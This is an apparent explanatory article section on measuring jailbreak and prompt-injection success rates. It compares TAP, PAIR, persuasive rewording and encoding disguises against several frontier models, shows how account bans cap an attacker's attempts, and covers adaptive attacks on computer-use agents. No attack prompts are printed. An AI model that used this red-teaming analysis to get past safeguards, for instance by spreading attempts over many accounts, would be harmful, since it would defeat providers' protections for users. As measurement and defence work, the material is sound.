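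Success rates per attempt in a competition also depend on which challenges people spend their attempts on. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 security challenges. Of these attempts, 1.97% succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. The hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded. Without that challenge, the overall success rate per attempt would have been about 2.6%.

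### Early successes against Opus 4.8 and the Fable models

In June 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published a test of jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

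The study defines its success rate as successes divided by attempts, but an attempt means something different for each attack:

| Attack | One attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | A whole search, up to three rounds deep | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | A whole search, with up to 96 rewrites | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Persuasive rewording | One reworded request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
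| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | One of six disguised versions of a request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The first two rows are therefore success rates over many tries, and the last two are ASR@1. The fixed disguises' success rate would still be low if a request counted as a success when any of the six worked. Their 80 successes on Opus 4.8 cover at most 1.0% of the requests, and their 17 on Fable 5 cover at most 0.2%.

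The difference in the number of attempts matters more for Fable 5.1, where one persuasive rewording did almost as well as a whole TAP search. Several rewordings per request might have done better than TAP, but Franco did not test this. PAIR's rates come from part of the request set, about 4,300 requests for Opus 4.8 and 3,800 for Fable 5.

Most of the iterative attacks' successes came early. On Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 TAP successes came in the first round, and on Fable 5, 247 of 477 did. These totals don't match the 685 and 393 confirmed successes that Franco reports elsewhere, so the counts by round may follow a different rule. PAIR's successes on Opus 4.8 came mostly in the first two rounds.

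Franco concludes that more rounds help an attacker little. The figures support this for TAP's second and third rounds. On Fable 5.1, the first round broke 4.7% of requests, and the next two together broke 4.1% of the rest, or about 2% each. A mix of easy and hard requests would produce this pattern even if TAP improved its prompts from round to round, because the easy ones succeed first and the hard ones remain for later rounds. The search never went past three rounds, so the result doesn't show what 50 or 200 would achieve.

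Early stopping may have hidden some later successes. During each search, a fast scoring model flagged answers that were harmful enough to stop the search, and the five judges checked only those answers. On Opus 4.8, they confirmed 15.5% of PAIR's flagged answers. PAIR had 333 confirmed successes, so about 1,800 of its 4,346 searches must have had an answer flagged by mistake, and any that stopped there lost their remaining tries.

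The two attacks tried on all three models succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, at 8.2%, compared with 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the difference from Fable 5. If only one or two of the five judges have to agree, the success rate is higher against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1.

### Bans and account limits

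All these tests let the attacker fail without consequences. A company that hosts a model can close an account after suspicious requests, which limits how many attempts its owner gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. An attempt can then end in success (p), in a ban ((1 − p) × d) or in neither, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

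p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table shows hypothetical results for p = 1%. Without bans, 100 independent attempts would succeed 63% of the time.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Average attempts per account | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.2% | 62% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 9.6% |

The relevant k is therefore roughly the number of accounts an attacker can open times the number of attempts each account lasts. At a 10% chance of a ban, ten accounts allow about 92 attempts. A provider can lower k without changing the model by detecting failed attempts more often or by making new accounts harder to get.

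Published values of k count attempts per request, but a ban ends an attacker's attempts on all requests. An attacker who has 20 harmful requests and can expect 50 attempts before a ban has an average of 2.5 attempts per request.

In prompt injection, the attacker often has no account to ban, because the agent belongs to the victim. The defender can block the sender or website instead, but only after noticing the planted text. If the agent ignores the text, the user may never know that someone tried.

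A defence that every determined attacker eventually gets past can still be useful if they fail many times first. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a prompt-injection contest in which teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 unsuccessful submissions against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language-model judge. If a provider noticed 1% of failures, an attacker would have a 41% chance of failing 89 times unnoticed, but only a 0.6% chance of failing 506 times unnoticed.

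These averages overstate what a typical successful team needed. Their standard deviations are larger than the averages, which suggests that a few teams made many submissions and most made far fewer. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they can't be converted into an ASR@k.

### Attempts that build on earlier failures

The independence formula assumes that failures don't change the chance of success on the next attempt. For an adaptive attack they do. Let hⱼ be the chance that attempt j succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. Then for any attack on a given request,

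q(k) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

This reduces to the familiar formula only if every h is the same. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each refusal raises the chance by one percentage point, so that it reaches 10% on the tenth attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with 9.6% if every attempt stayed at 1%. The chance per attempt can also fall, for example if the provider adds a filter after seeing the first failures.

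Two adaptive attacks can therefore differ widely in how they use the same budget. *SIR* (2026) tested two on agents that operate a computer, with ten runs per task for each. The paper's own method broke far more tasks than the other, MUZZLE, and on average needed about half as many runs to reach its first success. That average covers only tasks that a method eventually broke, which favoured MUZZLE because its successes were mostly on easy tasks. MUZZLE also refined its attacks on a separate language model before each run, and the budget of ten does not include that work.

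The formula for saved attempts doesn't apply to adaptive attacks either. To estimate ASR@10, a tester has to use the first ten attempts in order and restart the attack from the beginning for each additional independent measurement. The same problem affects ASR@1. If Shade improves its attacks over its 200 attempts on a scenario, its first attempt may succeed much less often than its average attempt.
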